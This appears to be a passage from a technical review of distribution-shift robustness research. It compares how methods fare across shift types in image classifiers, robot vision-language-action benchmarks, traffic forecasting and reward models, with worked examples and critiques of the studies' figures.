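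Let p be the distribution of the training data and q that of the test data. The letter z stands for a feature that does not determine the label, such as the colour of a digit, and y stands for the label. S is the set of values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T is the set of values that occur in both. The two measures are:

D_div(p, q) = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor(p, q) = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

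Diversity shift is half the total probability of the feature values that only one dataset contains. Correlation shift adds up how much the probability of each label changes between the datasets, over the feature values that both contain. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either dataset. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

An invented example shows the calculation, with sums in place of the integrals. Half the training pictures are red and half are green. The test pictures are 40% red, 40% green and 20% blue. Blue occurs only in the test data, so the diversity shift is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. In training, 90% of red pictures and 10% of green ones are squares, and the rest are hearts. In the test data, half the pictures of each colour are squares. For red, the changes in the label probabilities add up to |0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.8, and the total for green is the same.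 The correlation shift is therefore ½ × 2 × √(0.5 × 0.4) × 0.8 ≈ 0.36.

These two measures nearly match the three shifts of Wiles and colleagues. An unseen-data shift is a diversity shift, and a spurious correlation usually produces a correlation shift. Low-data drift fits less well, because if blue is rare but not absent in training and its link to shape stays the same, its rarity adds nothing to either measure.

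Nobody has a list of the features in a real photograph, so the researchers estimate both quantities. They train a network to tell whether an example, shown with its label, comes from the training data or the test data, which requires it to find features that differ between the two. They reduce each picture to eight such features and estimate how densely each dataset fills the resulting space. Regions where one density is close to zero count towards diversity shift, and regions where both are high enough count towards correlation shift. The researchers approximate the integrals with 10,000 random points.

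| Dataset | Estimated diversity shift | Estimated correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Most of the datasets fall clearly on one side, but the exact figures are unreliable. The estimate for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum of 1 and has an error of 0.80. When the researchers replaced their usual network on PACS, one estimate was 2.68. The estimated diversity shift for ImageNet-R is close to zero, which is puzzling because its renditions are mostly new to ImageNet models. On PACS, where the domains are also styles of picture, the estimate is 0.81. Because the method needs examples from the test data, developers can't use it to anticipate a shift that nobody has sampled yet.

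### How the algorithms scored

Ye and colleagues tested the algorithms on four datasets with mainly diversity shift (PACS, Terra Incognita, Camelyon17 and OfficeHome) and three with mainly correlation shift (Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO). OfficeHome contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles. In CelebA, the task was to predict whether a person was blond, and hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data. In NICO's training photographs, most animals were in forests or on grass and most vehicles were on snow or beaches, and the test set reversed this.

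For each dataset, an algorithm scored +1 if its accuracy was above ERM's error bar, −1 if it was below and 0 if it was inside. The table gives the total scores for ERM and five of the algorithms, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Algorithm | Diversity shift, four datasets | Correlation shift, three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 (70.5%) | 0 (63.1%) |
| RSC | +2 (71.1%) | −1 (62.9%) |
| MMD | +2 (69.7%) | −1 (68.5%) |
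| SagNet | +1 (70.4%) | −2 (62.0%) |
| VREx | −1 (70.0%) | +1 (71.7%) |
| Group DRO | −1 (68.9%) | +1 (63.7%) |

RSC trains a network while hiding the features it relies on most, SagNet tries to make the network ignore an image's style, and VREx penalises differences in error between domains. None of the 15 algorithms scored above zero in both groups. The published average for RSC under correlation shift is 61.4%, but its three accuracies average 62.9%.

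Many of the scores behind this apparent trade-off come from tiny differences. ERM's error bar on PACS was 0.0 after rounding, so SagNet got +1 there for scoring 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%, although its own error was 0.4 points. MMD's +2 came from three wins over ERM, by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 points, and one loss, by 4.3 points on Terra Incognita, so its average under diversity shift was lower than ERM's. Under correlation shift its score was negative, but its average was 5.4 points higher than ERM's because it did so well on Colored MNIST.

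The positive scores of VREx and Group DRO also come from Colored MNIST. VREx beat ERM there by 26.4 points and Group DRO by 2.6, but both stayed within ERM's error bar on CelebA and NICO. IRM had the highest accuracy on Colored MNIST, 60.2% against ERM's 29.9%, but was 1.8 points below ERM on CelebA. An algorithm can therefore improve accuracy greatly on one correlation shift and slightly reduce it on another.

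For Colored MNIST and CelebA, Ye and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings with data from the test domain, a practice that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject for benchmarking. They did so because, under a strong spurious correlation, the model with the best accuracy on the training domains is often the one that relies most on the shortcut. A developer without test data would face the same problem and could not solve it this way. Users should therefore not expect the large gains on Colored MNIST, which show what an algorithm can do with good settings.

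The researchers also ran a small test on ImageNetV2, where they had estimated a strong correlation shift. ERM scored 32.4%, CORAL 31.9%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%. RSC scored lowest, although it had been the best of the four under diversity shift. This result fits their account, but it comes from a single dataset, and the difference between ERM and CORAL is about as large as the error. The researchers say that their scores reflect only a relative degree of robustness, and that it is unclear whether the results within each group follow a real pattern.

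### Combining shifts in the same data

*OoD-Bench* compares kinds of shift across different datasets, so a difference between its two groups could come from the images as well as from the shift. Jeon and colleagues avoided this by creating all their controlled shifts from the same datasets. They used dSprites, Shapes3D, SmallNORB, CelebA and DeepFashion, which have labels for several factors.

The combined shifts apply each kind of shift to a different factor. In one dSprites example, squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue in all but about 1% of the training pictures, which creates a spurious correlation between colour and shape. Training backgrounds are always orange or green, and purple backgrounds appear only in the test set, which creates an unseen-data shift. Shape size varies evenly. The test set contains all 81 combinations of shape, colour, background and size equally often.

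Each dataset has three factors besides the label. Each of the three shifts can apply to any one factor, which gives 9 single-shift cases. Each of the three possible pairs of shifts can apply to the factors in six ways, which adds 18 cases. All three shifts together can also apply in six ways, so there are 33 cases per dataset and 165 across the five datasets. Adding the original versions of iWildCam, fMoW and Camelyon17 gives 168 pairs of training and test data.

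In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) had already built four datasets, each with two simultaneous shifts, to test their training method. The later study is more systematic because it also includes each shift alone.

Accuracy tended to fall as more shifts were combined. The exception was spurious correlation, the hardest single shift. It was harder than low-data drift and unseen-data shift together, and adding either of them to it barely reduced accuracy further.

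The effects are not additive under the interaction formula from the factorial design. In an invented example, a model scores 90% without a shift, 45% with a spurious correlation and 80% with an unseen background. Adding the two losses predicts 35% for the combination. If the model scores 45% under both shifts, the interaction is +10 points, compared with −16 for the French shop fronts and the old camera.

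There are two plausible reasons why the new background causes only a small extra drop in accuracy. First, accuracy may already be near chance. If the test set has three equally common shapes and colours, a model that names shapes purely by their colour is right a third of the time, which is no better than guessing, so a new background can't lower its accuracy much further. Second, such a model may never have learned to use the background, so changing it has no effect. In either case, the small extra drop does not show that unseen backgrounds are harmless. They may start to matter once a better method has stopped the model from relying on colour.

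The experiment also leaves out the case that worried Alavi, in which two shortcuts lead to the wrong answer at once. Jeon and colleagues combined different kinds of shift but did not apply the same kind to several factors, so they did not test two spurious correlations together, which might well be worse than one.

Some datasets were very small. On Shapes3D, the training set had 65 images for a spurious correlation and 624 for low-data drift, so a comparison between them would not separate the effect of the kind of shift from the effect of the amount of data. The researchers therefore compared the difficulty of the shifts mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where they could keep the sizes nearly equal. The DeepFashion test set had only 80 images, so each one accounts for 1.25 percentage points of accuracy.

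### Augmentation on real images

Jeon and colleagues conclude that hand-designed augmentations performed best overall on both synthetic and real-world datasets. Their controlled experiments support this fairly well. Without pretraining, the four augmentations averaged 69.8% over all the controlled shifts, compared with 62.4% for a plain ResNet-18. With pretraining, the figures were 83.7% and 81.5%.

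Their results on the three real-world datasets are less favourable. The table shows accuracy on shifted data.

| Model | iWildCam | fMoW | Camelyon17 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no pretraining | 51.8% | 27.1% | 82.8% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 53.4% | 28.6% | 75.9% | 52.6% |
| Four augmentations, no pretraining | 49.8% | 29.7% | 74.2% | 51.2% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 59.5% | 41.1% | 84.4% | 61.6% |
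| ResNet-50, pretrained | 66.8% | 49.8% | 86.8% | 67.8% |
| Four augmentations, pretrained | 66.3% | 49.2% | 89.4% | 68.3% |

Without pretraining, the augmentations scored 2.7 points lower on average than the plain ResNet-18, and all four scored below it. Most of the loss came from Camelyon17, where they were 8.7 points behind, although they were 2.6 points ahead on fMoW. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy on Camelyon17 varies by several points between training runs, so the size of that loss is uncertain, but it is consistent with the earlier study, where colour jitter hurt performance on the same tissue images.

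With pretraining, the augmentations beat ResNet-18 by 6.6 points on average, but this comparison may be unfair. Jeon and colleagues write that every algorithm used a ResNet-18 as its base. Yet on iWildCam, they measured exactly the same memory use for all four augmentations as for a ResNet-50, 11,640 MiB, compared with 3,274 MiB for the ResNet-18. If the augmented models were ResNet-50s on all three datasets, they should be compared with the plain ResNet-50, and the gain from augmentation shrinks to 0.5 points.

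The choice of baseline also changes how many methods look reliable. The study includes 16 methods that change the training data or procedure rather than the architecture. Without pretraining, none of them beat ResNet-18 on all three real-world datasets, but two, SagNet and CausIRL-CORAL, beat ResNet-50 on all three. CausIRL-CORAL, which reduces differences in features across the training data, led by only 0.01 points on iWildCam. With pretraining, seven methods beat ResNet-18 on all three datasets, but only AutoAugment and ADA beat ResNet-50 on all three. AutoAugment applies combinations of image operations that an earlier search had selected, and ADA adds adversarial versions of the training pictures.

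### Do gains carry over to other shifts?

Jeon and colleagues report that a method that helps under one shift tends to help under others, even if its inventors designed it for just one. Wiles and colleagues emphasise that the best method differs between shifts and datasets, and Ye and colleagues found no algorithm that beat ERM under both kinds of shift they studied.

Part of the disagreement disappears because whether a method helps under several shifts is a separate question from which method helps most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one method adds 6 points under a spurious correlation and 2 under an unseen-data shift, while another adds 3 and 5. Both methods help under both shifts, as Jeon and colleagues would expect, but which one helps more depends on the shift. The averages reported by Wiles and colleagues are similar. Pretraining, learned augmentation and standard augmentation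 all helped under all three shifts, and only their order changed.

Averaging explains more of the difference between Jeon and colleagues' results and those of the other two studies. When Jeon and colleagues compare shifts, they average each figure over five datasets. Suppose that, under every kind of shift, inverting colours adds 4 points on one dataset and takes away 2 on another. The average gain is 1 point each time, so the method looks consistent across shifts even though it does harm on one of the two datasets. Much of the inconsistency in the other two studies is between datasets. Jeon and colleagues' own real-world results also vary by dataset, as augmentation lowers performance on Camelyon17 and raises it on fMoW.

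For each dataset, the controlled shifts also share one set of test pictures, so a method that suits those pictures will do well under every shift. The researchers found that all four augmentations raised accuracy even when the training data had no shift. Some of the consistent gain may therefore be the ordinary benefit of augmenting a small training set and have little to do with robustness. However, Wiles and colleagues found that augmentation did worse when data were scarce, which counts against this explanation. When Jeon and colleagues trained on two and three times as many pictures from Shapes3D and CelebA, the overall trend stayed similar, with some differences.

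Pretraining can also turn a gain into a loss. PnD, a method designed to remove spurious correlations, beat the plain ResNet-18 by 5.7 points on the controlled datasets when neither was pretrained, but was 3.9 points worse when both were.

*OoD-Bench* provides the most direct evidence that gains don't carry over from one kind of shift to another, because its scores change sign between the two groups. But many of its differences are very small, and its groups consist of different datasets. The study that holds the pictures fixed is a better guide, and its gains mostly did carry over, on average. None of the three studies gives much reason to expect a gain on one dataset to carry over to a very different one. A developer who has seen an augmentation work on animal photographs under one shift could reasonably try it on similar photographs under another, but would need a new test before using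 it on tissue slides.

### What a uniform test set leaves out

In the controlled experiments of Wiles and colleagues and of Jeon and colleagues, every combination of factors is equally common in the test data. This prevents good accuracy on common combinations from masking poor accuracy on rare ones. But the combinations are rarely equally common where people use models, and whether a method seems to help can depend on how much weight each combination gets.

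Suppose a method raises accuracy on images from an old scanner from 40% to 60% and lowers it on images from a new scanner from 95% to 93%. If the test set contains equal numbers of both, average accuracy rises from 67.5% to 76.5%. At a hospital where only 5% of images come from the old scanner, average accuracy falls from 92.25% to 91.35%. The hospital might still want the method if errors on the old scanner's images were especially harmful, but it could not see this trade-off from the average on the evenly split test set.

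A uniform test also removes every link between the label and the other factors. In deployment, a shortcut may keep working, as the chest tubes would at a hospital where they are just as common. A method that teaches the model to ignore the shortcut may then lower accuracy.

The controlled shifts cover only labelled factors with enough pictures for each combination. For CelebA, these were black hair, smiling and straight hair. Jeon and colleagues list the uniform test set and the limited range of factors among their study's weaknesses, and suggest that image generators could supply the missing combinations.

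They tested seven general-purpose models from 2021 to 2024, including CLIP and GPT-4o, without any training on the task. The models averaged 82.3% on the five controlled datasets but 32.2% on the real-world datasets iWildCam, fMoW and Camelyon17. These models are now old, and even then fine-tuning could raise the low scores. On iWildCam, it raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes pictures and text, from 4.6% to 91.1%.

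## Tests of language, robot and driving models under several shifts

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture, a robot chooses a series of movements, so one mistake changes what it sees next. Conditions can also change while it works. Most recent tests of robot models build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many of the models tested are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. The best models succeed in well over 90% of LIBERO's standard tests, where conditions closely resemble those in training.

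### Seven changes to a robot's task

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten robot models, varying seven factors one at a time. The average success rate fell by 62 percentage points when they moved the main camera and by 60 when the arm started in a different position. It fell by only 23 points with new background textures and 25 with reworded instructions.

The small loss from rewording is misleading, because a model can also score well on this factor by ignoring its instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger models, a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four task suites and fell significantly only on the suite of long tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

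The table shows success rates on the seven factors for four versions of OpenVLA-OFT. The first lacks the robot's wrist camera. The "joint" version was trained on all four suites together, and the last is the joint version trained further on more than 20,000 successful runs from an expanded LIBERO with more varied scenes.

| Factor changed | No wrist camera | Standard | Joint | Joint, trained on varied scenes |
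|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main camera | 10.4% | 56.4% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Arm's starting position | 38.7% | 31.9% | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Instruction | 70.5% | 79.5% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Light | 76.8% | 88.7% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 93.6% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 49.9% | 75.8% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 69.9% | 74.2% | 68.7% | 77.6% |

The wrist camera helps on five factors, makes almost no difference on background, and lowers performance by 6.8 points on starting position. The extra training helps on all seven, by between 2.2 and 37.2 points, but the result on starting position is still slightly below the standard version's.

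Newer methods also have uneven gains. In *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the FlowMem method raised the success rate from 80.2% to 88.4% under camera changes and from 77.5% to 88.3% under noise, but added only 0.3 points when the starting position changed and 0.4 when the instructions changed. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses movements relative to the robot's current observation instead of in fixed room coordinates. It beat the other models in that comparison on six factors but came 1.4 points behind the best one on changed instructions. This is unsurprising because the method changes how the model represents movements, not how it processes text.

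Even so, overall scores are rising. According to *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO tests and 80.03% of LIBERO-Plus tests, without training on LIBERO-Plus. Its LIBERO-Plus score is about as high as OpenVLA-OFT's after its extra training.

### The same models on a second benchmark

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 models on eight LIBERO tasks under 42 shifts. Twenty-two are static, meaning they are in place before the robot starts. The other 20 are runtime shifts, which happen during the task. For example, someone moves the target, an obstacle appears or a camera cuts out. Static shifts lowered the models' average success by 25 to 42 points, and runtime shifts by 17 to 33.

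The benchmark includes the joint version of OpenVLA-OFT and the version with extra training from *LIBERO-Plus*, and the gain from that training didn't carry over to the benchmark's shifts. The model with extra training scored 59.2% on the static shifts and 63.8% on the runtime ones, while the joint version scored 59.3% and 64.3%. The extra training didn't help even on static changes of camera position. It had added 37 points on the main camera in *LIBERO-Plus*, but here the model with extra training averaged 9.6% and the joint version 13.8%.

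One likely reason is that the two benchmarks change the cameras differently. *LIBERO-Plus* moved only the main camera, so the wrist camera's view stayed familiar. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the shift can also disturb the calibration between cameras, and the affected cameras vary by task. On this test, the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera averaged 65.0% and the standard version 15.4%, whereas the standard version was 46 points ahead in *LIBERO-Plus*.

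No model led in every category of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. FastWAM succeeded in 97.8% of the unshifted tests but averaged 9.8% when images were noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded, while OpenVLA-OFT averaged 94.2% on the degraded images. LingBot-VA had the best average under runtime shifts, 81.8%, but averaged 12.1% when the fit between an object and its container changed. Cosmos Policy averaged 87.5% under that change.

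The timing of a shift also matters. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the target location for the object was changed before the task began, but 29.2% when it moved during the task. Camera changes had the opposite effect, with 6.3% success when the camera was changed before the task and 60.8% when it was changed during it. The two versions of a shift may also differ in size or duration, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

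Some remedies helped under certain disturbances and did harm under others. One was to pause the robot after a runtime shift. Pausing raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five models in this experiment but lowered it by 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT. With a pause, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 46% to 56% of the time under every disturbance. This was an improvement on its 5.4% success rate without a pause when the target had moved, but a drop from 95.4% when the instruction had only been rephrased.

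In one experiment, training on shifted examples did improve performance on every shift. The researchers trained π0.5, one of the 17 models, further on eight tasks with ten demonstrations each, then tested it on other tasks under the same five kinds of shift.

| Shift | π0.5 | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object moved | 61.9% | 68.8% | +6.9 |
| Destination moved | 71.0% | 73.2% | +2.1 |
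| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% | +76.5 |
| Camera calibration | 8.1% | 20.8% | +12.7 |
| Robot's state | 78.7% | 91.7% | +12.9 |

The average gain of 22.2 points comes mostly from the obstacle test. Without that test, the average gain is 8.7 points. The model was tested on new tasks but with kinds of shift it had already seen, so this experiment doesn't show whether the training would help with a sixth kind.

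### Robots under combined shifts

Evidence on combined shifts is mixed. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that most pairs of factors did not compound. For example, new table textures and new distracting objects together were no harder than new textures alone. If that held generally, researchers could study the factors separately.

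Fei and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion from tests of OpenVLA-OFT on pairs drawn from six kinds of change, with 2,000 trials for each condition. They left out rewritten instructions because the scores on those were deceptive. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure of the interaction simplifies to

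Δ = (s₁₁ × s₀₀ − s₁₀ × s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²

The gap is negative when success under both changes is lower than s₁₀ × s₀₁ / s₀₀, the rate expected if each change removed the same share of successes whether or not the other was present. The gaps they report are consistently negative, and they conclude that robustness to combined changes can't be broken down into robustness to each change.

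This interaction, like others, depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a hypothetical robot succeeds 96% of the time normally, 60% with a moved camera, 72% with noise and 36% with both. The ratio rule predicts 60 × 72 / 96 = 45% for the combination, so Δ is negative. In percentage points, however, the separate drops of 36 and 24 add up to the combined drop of 60, so the interaction is zero. Some of the gaps Fei and colleagues found might also disappear if measured in percentage points.

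*LIBERO-Pro2.0* adds ten pairs and ten triples of shifts and tests five models on them. It compares success under each combination with success under the hardest single shift in that combination. As the paper acknowledges, a lower score under the combination does not by itself show that the shifts interact, since two unrelated problems also do more damage together than either does alone.

Its most striking example combines a new object colour with a new fit between object and container. π0.5 succeeded 92.5% of the time with the new colour alone, 70.0% with the new fit alone and 12.5% with both. But all five models scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on this pair, and 12.5% is exactly one task in eight. It would be odd for five such different models to fall to about the same level, so perhaps the combination made seven of the eight tasks almost impossible for any of them. Six rounds of human review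 had checked that the tasks with single shifts were physically feasible.

Another pair of tests has the reverse problem. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about 20% of the time when something blocked the destination, but 60% of the time when the robot's state was disturbed as well. A second disturbance is unlikely to make a task easier, so the blockage in the combined test was probably milder or came at a different moment. These tests are weak evidence about how shifts interact until someone repeats them with exactly the same shifts alone and together.

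### Forecasting traffic

*ControlledShifts* tests models that predict where road users will go next. It takes about 45,000 recorded scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, and divides them into training and test scenes in three different ways, each meant to isolate one shift:

- **Background traffic.** The test uses the 15% of scenes with the most road users that do not affect the car's decisions, and deletes those road users.
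- **Safety.** The test uses the 15% of scenes with the highest risk score.
- **Road layout.** The test uses groups of scenes whose road maps differ most clearly from the rest.

The study does not combine the shifts. It trains every model itself on each training set, so its results show how the same architecture performs under three different shifts.

It scores each model in two ways, both of which compare the model's errors with those of a reference. For quality, the reference is the naive predictor, which lacks the map and the other road users. For stability, it is the same model trained and tested on a random split of the scenes. For each error measure, the score is

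√[(reference error / model error, familiar scenes) × (reference error / model error, shifted scenes)]

A score above 1 means the model does better than the reference. The study averages the score over five error measures and then over the three shifts, and the table gives the results.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
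| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive predictor | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite. Wayformer makes the best predictions overall, but its performance drops more under the shifts than MTR's does, and the naive predictor is the most stable. Someone choosing a model for a car would care mainly about quality, but a model can score well on one measure of quality and poorly on another. On the safety shift, Wayformer's quality is 4.99 for the distance between the predicted and actual final positions, and 0.87 for collisions, meaning predicted paths that pass within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path. It was much more accurate than the naive predictor but produced more of these collisions.

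Stability also partly measures how hard the test scenes are. The unfamiliar road layouts are mostly long, straight roads, where the naive predictor's final error was 7.7 metres, compared with 10.7 on the random split. Its stability score there is 1.19, probably because the roads are easier rather than because it can cope with new ones. The background-traffic test may change more than the amount of irrelevant traffic, because the crowded scenes it starts from may differ from quieter ones even after that traffic is removed.

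The study compares four architectures, ranging from 1.5 million to 27.2 million parameters, and does not test a robustness method. Each architecture was trained only once per split, so small differences in the scores may be noise.

### Language models, reward models and shortcuts

Studies of language models had found the same unevenness by 2023. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested five established robustness methods on BOSS, a benchmark they built from 20 datasets covering five language tasks. The methods helped in some cases but did not significantly improve on ordinary fine-tuning overall.

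In *Generalization Analogies* (2023), Clymer, Baker and colleagues studied reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. They created 69 shifts and collected the 15 hardest in the GENIES benchmark. Methods that draw on a reward model's internal representations generalised better than standard fine-tuning, but they still often failed to distinguish instruction-following from other behaviour that had accompanied it in training.

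In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that judge answers to questions about pictures. They trained a model on each of three datasets of human or AI preferences and tested it on the other two, giving six shifts. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on new data from the training source and 68.1% under the shifts. Each shift changes many things at once, including how people or programs wrote and rated the answers.

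Much of the loss came from a shortcut in the text. Reward models trained and tested without the pictures were on average only 1.2 points less accurate on data from the same source. In one dataset, the rejected answers were good answers with false details inserted, so a model could learn to spot irrelevant description without checking it against the picture.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the text alone and used it to decide how much each example should count:

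weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + full model's loss)

Suppose the full model's loss on an example is 0.3. If the text-only model finds the example easy, with a loss of 0.1, the weight is 0.25. If the text-only loss is 0.9, the weight is 0.75, so training concentrates on a case where the picture matters. Average accuracy under the six shifts rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on data from the training source fell by 1.2 points. In all six settings, the method also narrowed the accuracy gap between examples that the text-only model got right and those it got wrong.

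The new weights also improved the answers that the reward model selected. When a standard reward model trained on one of the datasets chose the best of 64 answers, the score on a test of visual skills fell to 39.9, from 43.4 without selection. With the new weights, the score rose to 44.5. However, the method targets one kind of shortcut, and all six shifts come from the same three datasets.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) test shortcuts more broadly in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They started with 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o, then a leading model, had answered wrongly, and looked for errors caused by a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. To check each feature, they generated pictures with and without it. They kept 124 shortcuts for which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

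None of the 15 models tested got more than 37.9% of the 124 original questions right, although random guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates their weakness, because a similar model had already failed the 124 questions.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on the rest. The generated pictures supplied ten examples of each shortcut, while the original pictures supplied only one.

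| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen shortcuts | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen shortcuts | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original shortcut pictures | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated shortcut pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated and ordinary pictures | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on many shortcuts clearly helped the models with shortcuts they had not seen. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had relied on shortcuts there. But the models may instead have learned to distrust the obvious answer, since the answer suggested by the misleading feature is wrong in every training picture with a shortcut. That habit would lower accuracy on ordinary questions,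 where the obvious answer is usually right. The test of unseen shortcuts used only about 25 original questions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but gains of 38 and 43 points are too large to be noise.

### Small variations on easy questions

Recent models are much stronger than those in the SpuriVerse study, and on simple tasks the remaining problem is often consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

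The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Repetition alone explains part of this drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gives four right answers in a row only 0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5% of the time. The lower figure therefore does not show that small changes in a question confuse the models. It still matters to anyone who wants to automate a task and can't check every result.

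Letting a model reason for longer is a common way to improve its answers. Kelly and colleagues found that this helped far less on visual questions than on questions about text and symbols, even though errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

### Unknown training data

A difficulty with all these tests of general-purpose models is that people outside the developer usually don't know what was in a web-trained model's training data. A supposedly new picture style may therefore have been in that data, as renditions were in CLIP's. Yang and colleagues consider it impractical to label the possible shortcuts in such large collections, so they started with a model's errors instead of its training data.

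Researchers have two partial remedies for not knowing what a model was trained on. *ControlledShifts* trains its models from scratch on known scenes, which removes the uncertainty but is too expensive for the largest models. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and made only about a fifth of the exam public. A model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the hidden questions, but it could still have been trained on very similar ones.

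Published benchmarks can also become training data. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes 39,390 example runs for training and keeps its eight test tasks separate. A model trained on those runs will face new tasks in the test but familiar kinds of shift, so its score would be hard to compare with that of a model that had not been trained on those shifts.

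## Why a fix for one shift can fail or do harm on another

A robustness method usually changes which features a model relies on. If a new shift disturbs features whose use the method didn't change, the method may not help. If the shift disturbs features the model now relies on more, accuracy can fall below that of a model without the method. Several causes like these can explain uneven results, and each implies what should happen on further shifts.

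### Shifts that the method does not address

Augmentations that disrupt texture helped models classify the artworks in ImageNet-R but barely helped with images of French shop fronts. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation may mainly reduce reliance on texture, or that existing augmentations may not be diverse enough to imitate high-level changes such as a new style of building.

Further tests could separate these explanations. An image generator could give the North American shops French-style façades without changing the signs or windows. If existing augmentations are too narrow, training on these pictures should lower the error rate in France. Paintings of North American shops would test the texture explanation. Texture augmentation should help with them, and if it doesn't, the problem may be recognising shop fronts rather than geography.

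The failure extends beyond shop fronts. Richards and colleagues found that neither common robustness methods nor larger models and datasets were enough to close the regional gap on household objects.

This mechanism explains why a method doesn't help, but not why it would do harm. Style transfer raised the error rate about as much on North American pictures as on French ones, so it seems to reduce accuracy in general, not just on the French pictures.

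### High and low frequencies

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a sky that gets lighter towards the horizon, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as sharp edges and grain. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) subtracted the original picture from the corrupted one to measure which frequencies each corruption changes. Random noise affects all frequencies equally, so it has far more fine detail than a photograph. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

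They then compared training methods on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C. "Noise training" means adding random noise to the training pictures. The table shows each method's accuracy.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise (grain, as in dim light) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
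| Pixelated | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |

Noise training gained 24.6 points on shot noise and lost 25.2 on reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues argue that noise makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to rely on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

The best evidence for this comes from networks that filter their input, because the filter changes the available frequencies without adding noisy pictures. On ImageNet, a filter that removed fine detail raised accuracy on pictures blurred as if by frosted glass from 41.9% to 60.0%, but lowered it on fog from 57.2% to 40.3%. A filter that removed low frequencies raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6%, but lowered it on random noise from 44.9% to 39.8%.

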